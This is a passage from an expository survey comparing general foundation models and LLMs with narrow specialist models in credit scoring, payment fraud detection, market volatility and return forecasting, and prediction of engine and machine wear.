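All three LLMs date from 2024 and are small, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. A stronger LLM might close much of the gap. It probably couldn't do much better than LightGBM, because LightGBM reached only 0.73 after training on hundreds of thousands of loans, and defaults often follow events, such as a job loss, that an application form can't reveal.

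### Stated reasons and actual influences

American lenders must give reasons for certain credit decisions, such as refusing a loan, so they need to know which facts affected a prediction. SHAP, a common tool for this, assigns each input part of the prediction. It adds the inputs in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes when each one is added.

Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of repayment for a typical borrower. Revealing one applicant's income raises this to 84%, and then revealing the grade lowers it to 76%. In the other order, the grade lowers it to 70% and the income raises it to 76%. Income moved the prediction by +4 and +6 points, so its SHAP value is the average, +5. The grade moved it by −8 and −10, so its value is −9. The two values add up to −4 points, the change from 80% to 76%.

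AlMarri and colleagues did this for 250 loans, with four random orders for each. Since every step needs new predictions, explaining one loan took about 440 calls to the LLM. The table shows how strongly some of the inputs influenced each model:

| Input | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
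| Length of loan (36 or 60 months) | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

LightGBM made little use of the loan's grade, which adds no information once the sub-grade is known, while all three LLMs relied on the grade more than on the sub-grade. LightGBM also learned from past loans that a loan's length matters, but the LLMs hardly used it.

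The researchers then asked each LLM whether particular inputs make repayment more or less likely. All three answered that more debt relative to income makes it less likely. Yet at high debt levels, the debt-to-income ratio raised Gemma's predicted chance of repayment. A loan officer who trusted Gemma's answer would be wrong about whether it overestimates or underestimates heavily indebted applicants' chance of repayment.

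AlMarri and colleagues conclude that LLMs' explanations often fail to match their SHAP values, but their evidence is too limited to show this. They compared two inputs in detail and found one clear mismatch in one model. They also asked the LLM about each input in general, without showing it a loan, so its answers were general statements about lending, not explanations of particular predictions.

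SHAP values can mislead when inputs are correlated. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate appeared to raise the chance of repayment, the opposite of what the LLMs' values showed. LendingClub charges riskier borrowers higher rates, so when the model also uses the sub-grade, the rate's remaining effect can easily have the wrong sign.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer LLMs, but only on explaining other models' predictions. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given a LendingClub applicant's details and XGBoost's predicted risk, and had to name the four inputs, out of 24, that mattered most. Without examples, Claude did best, with 23% of its choices matching the top four by SHAP, compared with 17% for random picks. With two worked examples, GPT-4-turbo did best, at 38%.

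When Geng and colleagues gave the LLMs the SHAP ranking and asked them to repeat it, the LLMs made one mistake in 3,000 answers across both conventional models. A bank can therefore use an LLM to make SHAP results readable, but it shouldn't ask the LLM to guess why another model refused someone.

### Models pretrained on payment histories

Payment companies record the order, timing and amounts of billions of purchases, data that neither a loan table nor an LLM's training text contains. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes how Revolut, a financial technology company, trained its PRAGMA model on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of the records, and Revolut then adapted it to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks.

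According to Baesens and colleagues, Revolut reports that its model brought strong gains in credit scoring and fraud detection. The gains were smaller in predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, and making the model a hundred times larger hardly helped.

Visa's model, TREASURE, learns to predict both a card's next purchase and whether the current one is abnormal. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025, *TREASURE*) trained it on two years of card payments and tested it on a later month, which is closer to real use than a random split. Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, has a model with about 7 billion parameters that combines payment histories, tables of facts about each payment, and links between users. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*) tested it on live payments.

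The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. A chargeback is a payment that the cardholder's bank reverses, often because of fraud.

| Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TREASURE | Visa's existing system | 111% better at detecting abnormal payments |
| TREASURE | The same network trained only to detect them | 8% better |
| Antom | XGBoost, refitted regularly | 26% lower chargeback rate |
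| Antom | Ant's existing neural network for tables | 16% lower chargeback rate |
| Antom, on a business left out of pretraining | The same network without pretraining | 34.5% better on an unnamed business measure |

Most of Visa's improvement came from a better network, and only a little came from training it on many tasks. The extra tasks could also hurt performance. When Yeh and colleagues weighted all tasks equally, the model scored less than a fifth as well as Visa's existing system. Visa keeps its detection measure secret, so outsiders can't tell how much an 8% gain matters.

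The live Antom test is stronger evidence. Ant randomly assigned payments to the three models. From August to mid-October 2026, it used each model's scores to choose which 0.5% of that model's payments to act on, and the chargeback rates in the table come from this stage. Han and colleagues lead with a larger figure, a 38% lower loss rate than XGBoost. This figure seems to cover more businesses, and they don't explain how it fits with the first two months, when Ant didn't act on payments using any of the models.

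Part of Antom's lead may come from its inputs. In an offline test, the full model caught 10% of risky payments in its top 0.5%, while a version with only the table of facts caught 0.3%. XGBoost might also do better with more information from the payment histories.

The comparisons with an identical network that wasn't pretrained better isolate the effect of pretraining, and they suggest that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment service, had only 732 risky payments in its training data. The pretrained model caught 28% of its risky payments after training on a tenth of the labels, while the same network without pretraining caught 10% after training on all of them. For two groups of merchants with more data, the pretrained model matched or slightly beat a network trained from scratch on all the labels after training on a quarter of them.

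These models are broad only within one domain. They can be applied to different merchants, or to both detecting fraud and choosing a payment route, but they would be useless for interpreting a patient's blood tests. Their design also limits them within finance. PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately, and its developers found that it detects money laundering poorly, because laundering shows up in links between accounts.

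The clearest result for lending comes from a narrow model, CADENCE, which Wu and Huang built for the small-business lender Slope. The 2.7-million-parameter model predicts when a business will next pay or be paid by each partner, and how much. Slope feeds these forecasts into its default model. In a test on real applications, the forecasts let Slope approve 18% more borrowers at the same loss rate. The test compared CADENCE with Slope's older method for finding regular payments, so it doesn't show that CADENCE beats PRAGMA.

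CADENCE also depends on general models. A fine-tuned LLM labels each transaction, for instance as payroll or a loan repayment, and a pretrained text model encodes the partner's name. The small network only has to learn the timing and amounts. Wu and Huang find that these labels help most when a payment stream is short, much as pretraining on hospital notes helped NYU's Lang1 most when it had few labelled examples.

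### Broad training, open-ended output and freedom to act

Broad training helped in lending and payments when the model was trained on the right kind of data and received local examples. TabPFN-3 was trained on tables and uses the bank's own loans as examples, while Antom was trained on payments and then on each business's fraud labels. The LLMs had by far the broadest training, but it was mostly on text, and they received no local loans. LightGBM's better results therefore show that broad training doesn't replace outcome data, but not that it is bad for credit scoring.

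Open-ended output is less of an advantage in lending. A lender needs one probability, and the reasons LLMs gave for their predictions weren't reliable. Still, a model can produce several kinds of output without losing accuracy. In *One Table, Many Queries*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that can predict a column, fill in missing values and generate new rows. Tabular foundation models did well at predicting and at filling in missing numbers, while specialists still produced the most realistic artificial tables.

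None of these models chose its own actions. Antom came closest, since its scores led to decisions on live payments within a quarter of a second, but separate software applied the company's rules and the 0.5% limit. If the model suddenly started scoring honest customers as fraudsters, the limit would cap the number of payments it could disrupt. The limit would not stop fraud the model missed, which Ant would discover only as the chargebacks came in.

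## Forecasting market volatility

Market volatility is a good place to compare narrow and general models because forecasts can be checked quickly. A bank that forecasts how much a share price will move tomorrow can check the result tomorrow evening, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The benchmark specialist model is also unusually simple, with only four coefficients.

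Volatility is the size of price movements, whatever their direction. To measure one day's volatility, analysts take the percentage change in price over each five-minute interval, square the changes and add them up. The sum is the realised variance, and its square root is the realised volatility. A typical large American stock has a realised volatility of about 1.6% a day, or 25% a year (the daily figure times the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year).

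Banks need volatility forecasts to price options and to estimate how much they could lose, and funds need them to decide how much of an asset to hold. Suppose a fund wants its value to fluctuate by 20% a year and splits its money between a stock and a risk-free account. If it forecasts a volatility of 25% for the stock, it puts 80% of its money there. If it forecasts 40%, it puts in half. If the forecast is too low, the fund holds too much of the stock and takes more risk than it intended.

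### A regression on three averages

Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and the effect fades slowly over weeks and months. The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which Fulvio Corsi introduced in 2009, captures this with the average volatility over the last day, week and month. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026) links the daily term to short-term trading and the other two to slower adjustments by institutions and the wider economy. Log-HAR applies the same regression to logarithms:

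log σ(tomorrow) = β₀ + β₁ log σ(day) + β₂ log σ(week) + β₃ log σ(month)

Here σ is realised volatility, the week is the last 5 trading days and the month is the last 22. The forecaster fits the four β values to the asset's own history by least squares. Logarithms reduce the influence of outliers, as *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) notes, and they keep the forecast above zero.

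For example, suppose β₀ is 0 and the other coefficients are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented values). If volatility was 2% today, 1.5% over the week and 1% over the month, the forecast is 2^0.5 × 1.5^0.3 × 1^0.2, or about 1.6%. The forecaster then raises this forecast by a few percent, because converting an average of logarithms back into volatility gives a number below the true average.

### How a general model forecasts an unfamiliar series

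Developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on huge numbers of series, such as temperatures, electricity use, shop sales and traffic, by having it predict what comes next in each. To forecast a new series, the model converts the recent values into units it can process, without any change to its weights. Google's TimesFM cuts the series into short blocks and turns each block into a vector. The original Chronos, from Amazon, divides the values by their average size and rounds each to one of about 4,000 levels, so it can predict the next level much as an LLM predicts the next word. Most of these models then use a transformer, the type of network inside LLMs, to relate the units to one another, which lets them pick up patterns such as a slow return to normal after a spike. The final layers output the next values, often as a range of possibilities with probabilities.

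This counts as zero-shot, but the model still receives the series' own recent outcomes, much as TabPFN-3 receives a bank's past loans. Like MedJev, it is general only in its training.

### Why forecasts that are too low cost more

Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compares the two kinds of model mainly by a measure called QLIKE (quasi-likelihood loss):

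QLIKE = (realised variance / forecast variance) − ln(realised variance / forecast variance) − 1

A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Unlike squared error, QLIKE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true variance is 1:

| Forecast variance | Squared error | QLIKE | Value to the fund, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 3.3% of wealth |
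| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3.9% |

The last column uses Brini's formula for the value of a forecast to a fund that targets 20% volatility, after subtracting a penalty for risk. With a forecast of 0.5, the fund holds 41% more of the asset than it intended, and with 1.5 it holds 18% less. The first error reduces the forecast's value about five times as much as the second, so QLIKE fits this use better than squared error.

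### Nine general models against eight specialists

Brini tested nine time-series foundation models, all zero-shot, and eight econometric models fitted separately to each asset. The 50 assets are 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, from the archive that Cipollini, Cruciani and colleagues (2026) describe in *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)*. Each model forecast volatility one, five and 22 trading days ahead, with new forecasts for each trading day until January 2026. Brini refitted the econometric models daily on the latest 1,000 days and gave the foundation models the same 1,000 days as input, except the smallest, which can take only 512.

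The table gives some of the loss ratios. Each ratio is a model's QLIKE divided by Log-HAR's on the same asset, averaged over the 50 assets. A ratio below 1 means the model beat Log-HAR.

| Model | Parameters | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM, from IBM) | 0.9 million | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 200 million | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 128 million | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
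| Moirai 2.0 | 11 million | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 205 million | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Lag-Llama | 2.5 million | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| HAR, without logarithms | 4 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| HARQ, an extended HAR | 5 | 1.264 | 1.194 | 1.078 |

Six of the nine foundation models never beat Log-HAR, and TimesFM and Sundial only match it one day ahead. TTM, the smallest, beats Log-HAR at all three horizons, but by less than 2%. One day ahead, its loss was lower than Log-HAR's on 37 of the 50 assets. Brini also ran a test that keeps every model it can't reliably distinguish from the best one. The test kept TTM for every asset and Log-HAR for at least 94% of them.

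For a fund with $1 million, switching from Log-HAR to TTM is worth about $200 a year before trading costs, while a perfect one-day forecast would be worth about $4,600. After trading costs, the gain from TTM rises to about $2,100, mostly because its forecasts change less from day to day, so the fund trades less.

For forecasts one day ahead, the foundation models' loss ratios range from 0.984 to 1.535. Brini concludes that the choice of foundation model matters more than the choice between a foundation model and an econometric one. This is right, though much of the range is due to Lag-Llama, since the next worst foundation model scores 1.169. The specialists also vary a lot, as HARQ shows, so a bank that picks either kind untested can get much less accurate forecasts than a four-coefficient regression would give.

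Training data may explain why some foundation models forecast volatility well, but model size clearly doesn't. An earlier release of TTM, pretrained without daily series, was less accurate than Log-HAR at all three horizons. The newer release included daily series but also had more training data overall, so it isn't certain that the daily series made the difference.

More flexible specialists did worse than Log-HAR. XGBoost, given the same three averages, had a one-day loss 17% higher, and the best neural network trained on each asset's own history had a loss 5% higher. A thousand days of data is probably too little for a flexible model to learn what the HAR equation already assumes. TTM is also a neural network, so its pretraining on other series probably explains why it did better than the other networks. However, Brini reports that the networks in *A machine learning approach to volatility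 forecasting* beat HAR by about 5% on squared error, with roughly three times as much training data. Brini could not fully explain why the results differ.

Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning helps. Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, found it essential for TimesFM. When Brini fine-tuned TTM on the volatility of more than 2,000 stocks, the model's loss ratio for 2022 to 2026 worsened from 0.983 to 0.999 one day ahead, but improved from 0.989 to 0.972 at 22 days. The results may differ because Goel and colleagues kept updating their model as new data arrived, whereas Brini trained once on data up to 2020, or because the studies used different models.

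The foundation models' pretraining data may have included market data from the test period. If this had helped, the models should have performed relatively worse on days after their developers last changed the weights. Brini found no significant decline in any of 27 comparisons, though TimesFM had only 83 such days.

### Correcting the level of the forecasts

At 22 days, Chronos-Bolt's squared error is about 4% lower than Log-HAR's, but its QLIKE is 18% higher. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts are lower than Log-HAR's and, as in the worked example above, only QLIKE penalises low forecasts heavily. On average, the realised variance was 1.61 times Chronos-Bolt's forecast and 1.31 times Log-HAR's.

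All 17 models forecast too low on average, partly because most of them forecast volatility, which Brini squared to get variance. If volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the best forecast of it is 2%, whose square is 4, but the average variance is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai also output only nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Brini averaged these, which leaves out the most extreme values, so part of the two models' poor performance comes from how their output was converted into one number.

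To see how much the level mattered, Brini multiplied each variance forecast by the model's average ratio of realised to forecast variance over its last 250 checked forecasts. This does for volatility what recalibration does for probabilities. The rescaled ratios below use an equally rescaled Log-HAR as the baseline:

| Model | 1 day, original | 1 day, rescaled | 22 days, original | 22 days, rescaled |
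|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 1.016 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.149 | 1.037 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 0.983 | 1.260 | 1.034 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version | 1.065 | 0.991 | 1.180 | 1.031 |

In one-day-ahead forecasts, TTM falls behind Log-HAR and the other three. Its original lead at this horizon therefore came from forecasting the average level better, not from tracking the ups and downs more closely. A better level still helps someone with no record of past forecasts, but a bank that has used a model for a year can use its record to rescale the model's forecasts. Rescaling cut Log-HAR's one-day loss by 2.4%, which is more than a bank would gain by switching to TTM.

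At 22 days, the same correction raised Log-HAR's loss by about 12%. A likely reason is that one market shock makes past forecasts look far too low, so the correction keeps inflating new forecasts long after the market has calmed. A bank should therefore test the correction separately for each horizon.

### Averaging a general and a specialist forecast

A bank can use both TTM and Log-HAR by averaging their forecasts. A plain average had loss ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons, slightly better than TTM alone each time. The average was significantly better than Log-HAR on 35 of the 50 assets one day ahead, but significantly better than TTM on at most 12, so it's fairer to say the average matches the best single model than to say it beats it.

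Averaging helps because the two models' errors differ somewhat and partly cancel. If two forecasts have the same mean squared error and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ) / 2 times that squared error. The correlation between TTM's and Log-HAR's one-day errors is 0.973, so the formula gives a reduction of 1.4%. The gain disappears if one forecast is much worse than the other, which may be why adding Gemma to LightGBM made loan predictions worse. QLIKE follows a different formula, but Brini found that about 90% of the QLIKE gain also came from differences between the two forecasts.

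The bank also doesn't have to guess which model will do better if it uses the average. When Brini divided the test into half-year blocks, the leading model changed about seven times per asset, so a bank that picks the model that led in the last period will often have the weaker one. One day ahead, though, a rescaled Log-HAR alone (ratio 0.976) does about as well as the average. The case for adding TTM is stronger at 22 days, where rescaling makes Log-HAR's forecasts worse.

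### Before and after March 2020

Brini split the results at 1 March 2020, when Covid-19 sent volatility up sharply. These are average QLIKE losses:

| Model | 1 day, before | 1 day, after | 22 days, before | 22 days, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| TTM | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.360 | 0.535 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.639 |
| HARQ | 0.199 | 0.248 | 0.345 | 0.606 |
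| Lag-Llama | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.556 |

Most of the rankings held. TTM and Log-HAR stayed close together. At the 22-day horizon, TTM was slightly behind before the shock and ahead afterwards. Forecast losses at that horizon rose for every model, as expected, because past volatility can't be used to predict a pandemic.

The biggest reversal was among the specialist models. HARQ and two similar extensions of HAR were the most accurate models before March 2020, but afterwards they were among the least accurate at the shorter horizons. In 2020, HARQ's one-day loss was about twice Log-HAR's. A bank that chose its model based on the earlier results could easily have picked HARQ. For stocks, however, the earlier period covered little more than a year.

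An analyst might have foreseen this weakness from HARQ's design. Brini fitted the three extensions to variance rather than to volatility or its logarithm, and attributes most of their overall shortfall to this method. Because variance is volatility squared, the most volatile days get much more weight in the fit. Lag-Llama did even worse in 2020, with a one-day loss 2.75 times Log-HAR's, and an analyst could not have foreseen that from its 2.5 million weights. But TTM's weights are just as hard to interpret, and its one-day loss in 2020 was slightly lower than Log-HAR's. A bank would have learned more from testing its model on a turbulent period than from knowing which kind of model it had.

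### Daily returns

Forecasting whether a stock will rise or fall is much harder, because daily returns have almost none of the persistence that makes volatility predictable. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast next-day returns for American stocks from 2001 to 2023. They measured accuracy by R² against a forecast of zero, so a negative value means that predicting no return at all would have had a smaller squared error. They also simulated a portfolio that each day buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against the tenth with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio is the yearly return divided by the yearly volatility. With the last 512 days of returns as input, the results were:

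| Model | R² | Direction right | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on stock returns | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 |
| Smaller Chronos, trained from scratch on stock returns | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 |

Nobody could have earned these Sharpe ratios in practice. CatBoost's simulated gains came almost entirely from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. Every reported strategy lost money under the highest trading costs tested. The ratios are still useful for comparing how well the models rank stocks.

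Chronos clearly lost to CatBoost, even though the zero-shot models may have had an advantage from pretraining data that overlapped with the test years. With only five days of input, Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so its ranking contained information but was inverted. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it extrapolated recent movements, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. Extrapolation suits many of the series used in general pretraining, but it systematically harms forecasts of daily returns.

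Toto, another foundation model, also ranked well but got the numbers badly wrong. Its zero-shot Sharpe ratio was 6.10, close to CatBoost's, but its R² was −111%.

Training Chronos from scratch on returns closed much of the gap. That version is a narrow specialist model with a foundation model's architecture, so its success doesn't show that broad training helps. More varied data helped in some cases. A small TimesFM trained from scratch on American returns had a Sharpe ratio of 3.61. Adding foreign returns and company data, such as profitability and debt, raised the ratio to 7.62, above CatBoost's. But replacing the company data with artificial series gave similar gains, so the variety of the data may have mattered more than its financial content.

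The results in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) look more favourable to general models. Pretrained models won eight of ten tasks on five large American stocks. However, they were compared with neural networks trained from scratch on a single stock's history, whereas CatBoost had been trained on thousands of stocks together. Among the pretrained models, only Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Google were significantly better than a forecast of zero return.

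## Detecting wear and faults in engines and machines

A volatility model forecasts the next values of the series it receives. An airline monitoring a jet engine instead wants to use sensor readings to estimate the engine's wear, which no sensor records. Developers pretrain time-series foundation models to continue a series or fill in its gaps, so it isn't obvious that this training helps estimate wear.

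### Simulated engines that run to failure

Records that follow a fault to breakdown are scarce because they are expensive to collect and companies often can't share them, as Ramasso and Saxena explain in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014). NASA's Ames Research Center therefore generated its own with C-MAPSS, a program that simulates a large turbofan engine. Each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear and loses efficiency and airflow at an exponential rate, according to *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008). For every cycle, roughly one flight, the data include 21 readings, such as temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. Each of the four main subsets covers one or two kinds of fault and either a single flight condition at sea level or six conditions at altitudes up to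 42,000 feet.

Researchers mostly use these data to predict whether an engine is near failure and how many cycles it has left. A newer version, N-CMAPSS, simulates engines over recorded real flights (Cheng and Miao, 2026, *CruiseBench*), but the studies below use the original.

### Is this engine near failure?

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) used the simplest subset, which has 100 engines, one kind of fault and one flight condition. They cut each engine's history into overlapping 30-cycle windows and called a window high-risk if it ended within 30 cycles of failure. In each of five rounds, they fitted the local models to 512 earlier, lower-risk windows from 80 engines and tested them on the other 20 engines, without training any model on high-risk windows.

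The small network in this comparison is an autoencoder, which compresses a window and then reconstructs it. It was trained only on fairly healthy engines, so it reconstructs worn ones badly, and the reconstruction error is the alarm score. Wen and Chen used MOMENT, a foundation model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of many kinds of series, in the same way but with its weights frozen. They also tried Isolation Forest, a 2008 method that splits the data at random and treats a window as abnormal if a few splits separate it from the rest. An alarm went off when a score exceeded 95% of the training scores.

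| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | High-risk windows caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 | 82% | 78% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.952 | 0.887 | 81% | 77% |
| MOMENT, frozen | 0.731 | 0.308 | 8% | 26% |

About 17% of the windows were high-risk, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.17. The ranking stayed the same when Wen and Chen moved the cut-off from 30 cycles to 15, 20 or 40.

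MOMENT probably did badly because it has seen so many kinds of series that it can reconstruct a worn engine's readings almost as well as a healthy engine's. Examples of healthy engines alone didn't fix this. When Wen and Chen fitted an Isolation Forest to MOMENT's internal features of the same 512 windows, AUROC was 0.64, far below the same method's score on the raw readings.

A classical method also outperformed MOMENT on recordings of factory pumps, though neither is good enough to rely on. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples, had an AUROC of 0.69 after fitting 160 recordings of healthy pumps, compared with 0.55 for MOMENT.

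In Wen and Chen's test on 12 buildings, the foundation model TimesFM 2.5 forecast the next hour's electricity use with lower error than LightGBM or a linear model. However, TimesFM received the last 48 hours of readings, while the two fitted models received only the calendar and the readings from one and 24 hours earlier. TimesFM's better forecasts did little to improve fault detection. Wen and Chen inserted artificial faults, such as spikes and stuck meters, and raised an alarm when a reading was far from its forecast. Its AUROC was slightly higher than LightGBM's (0.72 against 0.70), but only 4% of its alarms were correct, compared with 7% of LightGBM's.

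The foundation model is also slower and larger. On the same graphics card, MOMENT took 13.4 milliseconds per engine window, compared with 0.3 for the autoencoder. Its weights take up 138 megabytes, compared with 14 kilobytes. The speed difference doesn't matter for an engine that reports once per flight, but the size difference could matter for a cheap sensor that has to run the model itself.

Wen and Chen note that they tested small versions of the foundation models, without fine-tuning. They also note that the high-risk label is a stand-in calculated from the date of failure rather than an engineer's finding that something was wrong.

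### How many cycles remain?

An airline that overestimates an engine's remaining life may keep flying it for too long, while one that underestimates it only pays for early maintenance. NASA's score for this task therefore punishes late warnings more than early ones. If *d* is the predicted number of remaining cycles minus the true number, one engine adds

e^(d/10) − 1 if the prediction is too high (a late warning), or

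e^(−d/13) − 1 if it is too low (an early warning).

Suppose an engine has 30 cycles left. A prediction of 50 is 20 cycles late and has a penalty of e² − 1, or about 6.4. A prediction of 10 is 20 cycles early and has a penalty of e^(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7. The score is the sum of the penalties for all engines, and lower is better. Because the penalty grows exponentially, one prediction that is 60 cycles late adds about 402, which exceeds the combined penalty for 200 predictions that are each 10 cycles late. Researchers usually also report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalizes early and late errors equally.

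In *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance*, Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2026) tested five frozen foundation models. They used linear probing, training only a small layer on engines with known remaining lives.

They then added information from a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a machine that stays up to date with its sensors. They used only one thing such a twin would hold, a map of which sensor belongs to which component and which components connect. A small graph network, trained on the engines, combines the readings along this map. The foundation model's features for each sensor can then draw on that sensor's component and its immediate neighbours. These are some of the errors in cycles (RMSE):

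| Model | One condition, one fault | Six conditions, two faults |
|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, linear probe | 19.1 | 49.4 |
| TimesFM 2.5, linear probe | 17.9 | 48.6 |
| Moirai, linear probe | 16.4 | 38.2 |
| LSTM, an older specialist network | 16.1 | 28.2 |
| Graph network alone | 13.1 | 24.3 |
| Moirai with the graph network | 11.6 | 22.9 |
| DRLRULe, the best specialist | 12.2 | 18.9 |

With one flight condition, the combined model has the lowest RMSE. On the NASA score, which penalizes late warnings more than early ones, it does slightly worse than the best specialist (215 to 208, where lower is better), so an airline that worries mainly about late warnings has no reason to switch. Much of the improvement over plain Moirai comes from the graph network, which is a narrow model trained on these engines. Attaching sensors to the wrong components in the map raised the graph network's error by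 only about 7%, so the map's accuracy has a fairly small effect.

With six flight conditions, the specialist wins clearly, with a NASA score of 1,726 against 5,301. Altitude and speed also change the readings, so a model has to separate their effects from those of wear. DRLRULe uses the flight condition to normalise the readings, while Ma and colleagues gave their models only 14 sensors, so some of the specialist's lead may come from this extra information. Moirai does best of the five frozen models, probably because it processes all the sensors together. The other four process each sensor separately, and one sensor's readings are not enough to tell whether a temperature rose because of wear or because the aircraft descended.

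Dimidov and Frank (2026) tested LLMs on this task in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*. They showed Gemini models a plot of each engine's readings beside those of similar past engines. On the simplest subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 22.7 cycles and a NASA score of 1,488, compared with 14.5 cycles and 322 for a specialist LSTM. The smallest Gemini model had an error of 43 cycles, about the same as predicting the average life for every engine (42).

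### How the method and the task reverse the result

MOMENT looks much weaker in one of these studies than in the other, although both used a small frozen version on the same subset of simulated engines. In one, an alarm based on its reconstruction error missed 92% of the high-risk windows. In the other, a linear probe on its features had an error of 19.1 cycles, between the 18.5 and 21.0 of two older specialist models. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different measures. Still, MOMENT's features evidently contain a good deal of information about wear, but extracting it requires training a small model on labelled engines.

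*Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a frozen model, using real hourly sensor data and repair logs from two types of Nokia device. The frozen model, Chronos-2, turned the last five readings of every sensor into features, and a small trained network used these to predict the number of days until the next repair. The average error was 44 days on the first device, compared with 88 for the best specialist model, and 64 days on the second, compared with 95. A weighted sum of the features, used in place of the small network, had an error of 60 days on the first device, so most of the gain came from pretraining.

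The improvement is smaller for large errors. Mean squared error, which gives them more weight, fell by 33% on the first device and 19% on the second, so Chronos-2 is usually much closer but still makes some large errors. El-Ghoussani and colleagues give the number of labelled hours (about 297,000 for the first device) but not the number of failures, which matters because one failure can supply thousands of nearly identical labelled hours.

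The results of these studies fit what each task requires. Raising an alarm without examples of failure requires information about how that particular machine normally runs, which broad pretraining doesn't provide. For predicting remaining life, researchers have labels, so they can train a small model to pick out the relevant pretrained features. TimesFM needs no adaptation to forecast a building's electricity use because it was built for that task.

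Frozen foundation models with trained heads have had mixed results. In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), a larger frozen version of MOMENT with a small trained network located faults on power lines more accurately than the other models when it had 50 milliseconds of data, with an average error of 8.9% of the line's length. But in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), three methods built for classifying time series had higher average accuracy on 24 datasets than seven frozen foundation models with trained classifiers. That comparison slightly disadvantaged the foundation models because their scores were averaged over four classifiers, including the less suitable ones.

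### Machines and loads outside the training data

Fine-tuning can close the gap where a frozen model falls short. Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, tried to determine from an electric motor's current alone how many of its rotor bars were broken, from none to four. The test recordings came from loads absent from the training data. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

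| Model | Loads mostly between the training loads | Loads lighter than any in training |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 82% | 22% |
| MOMENT, frozen, with a linear classifier | 59% | 29% |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned with LoRA, with a linear classifier | 79% | Not tested |
| The same fine-tuned MOMENT, feeding a small LLM | 82% | Not tested |

The last model matched the small network but took about 500 times as long per prediction. A fine-tuned foundation model can also be less accurate than a small network. In Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues' *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), a network with fewer than 50,000 weights forecast one home's electricity use slightly better than a fine-tuned TimesFM.

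Every model that Silva tested on lighter loads failed, and a motor engineer could have predicted this from physics. Broken bars add a faint signal next to the 60 Hz mains frequency. At the heaviest load, this signal is 4.7 Hz away from the mains frequency, and four broken bars make it 17 decibels stronger than in a healthy motor. At the lightest load, it is only 0.5 Hz away and 2.4 decibels stronger, so it almost disappears.

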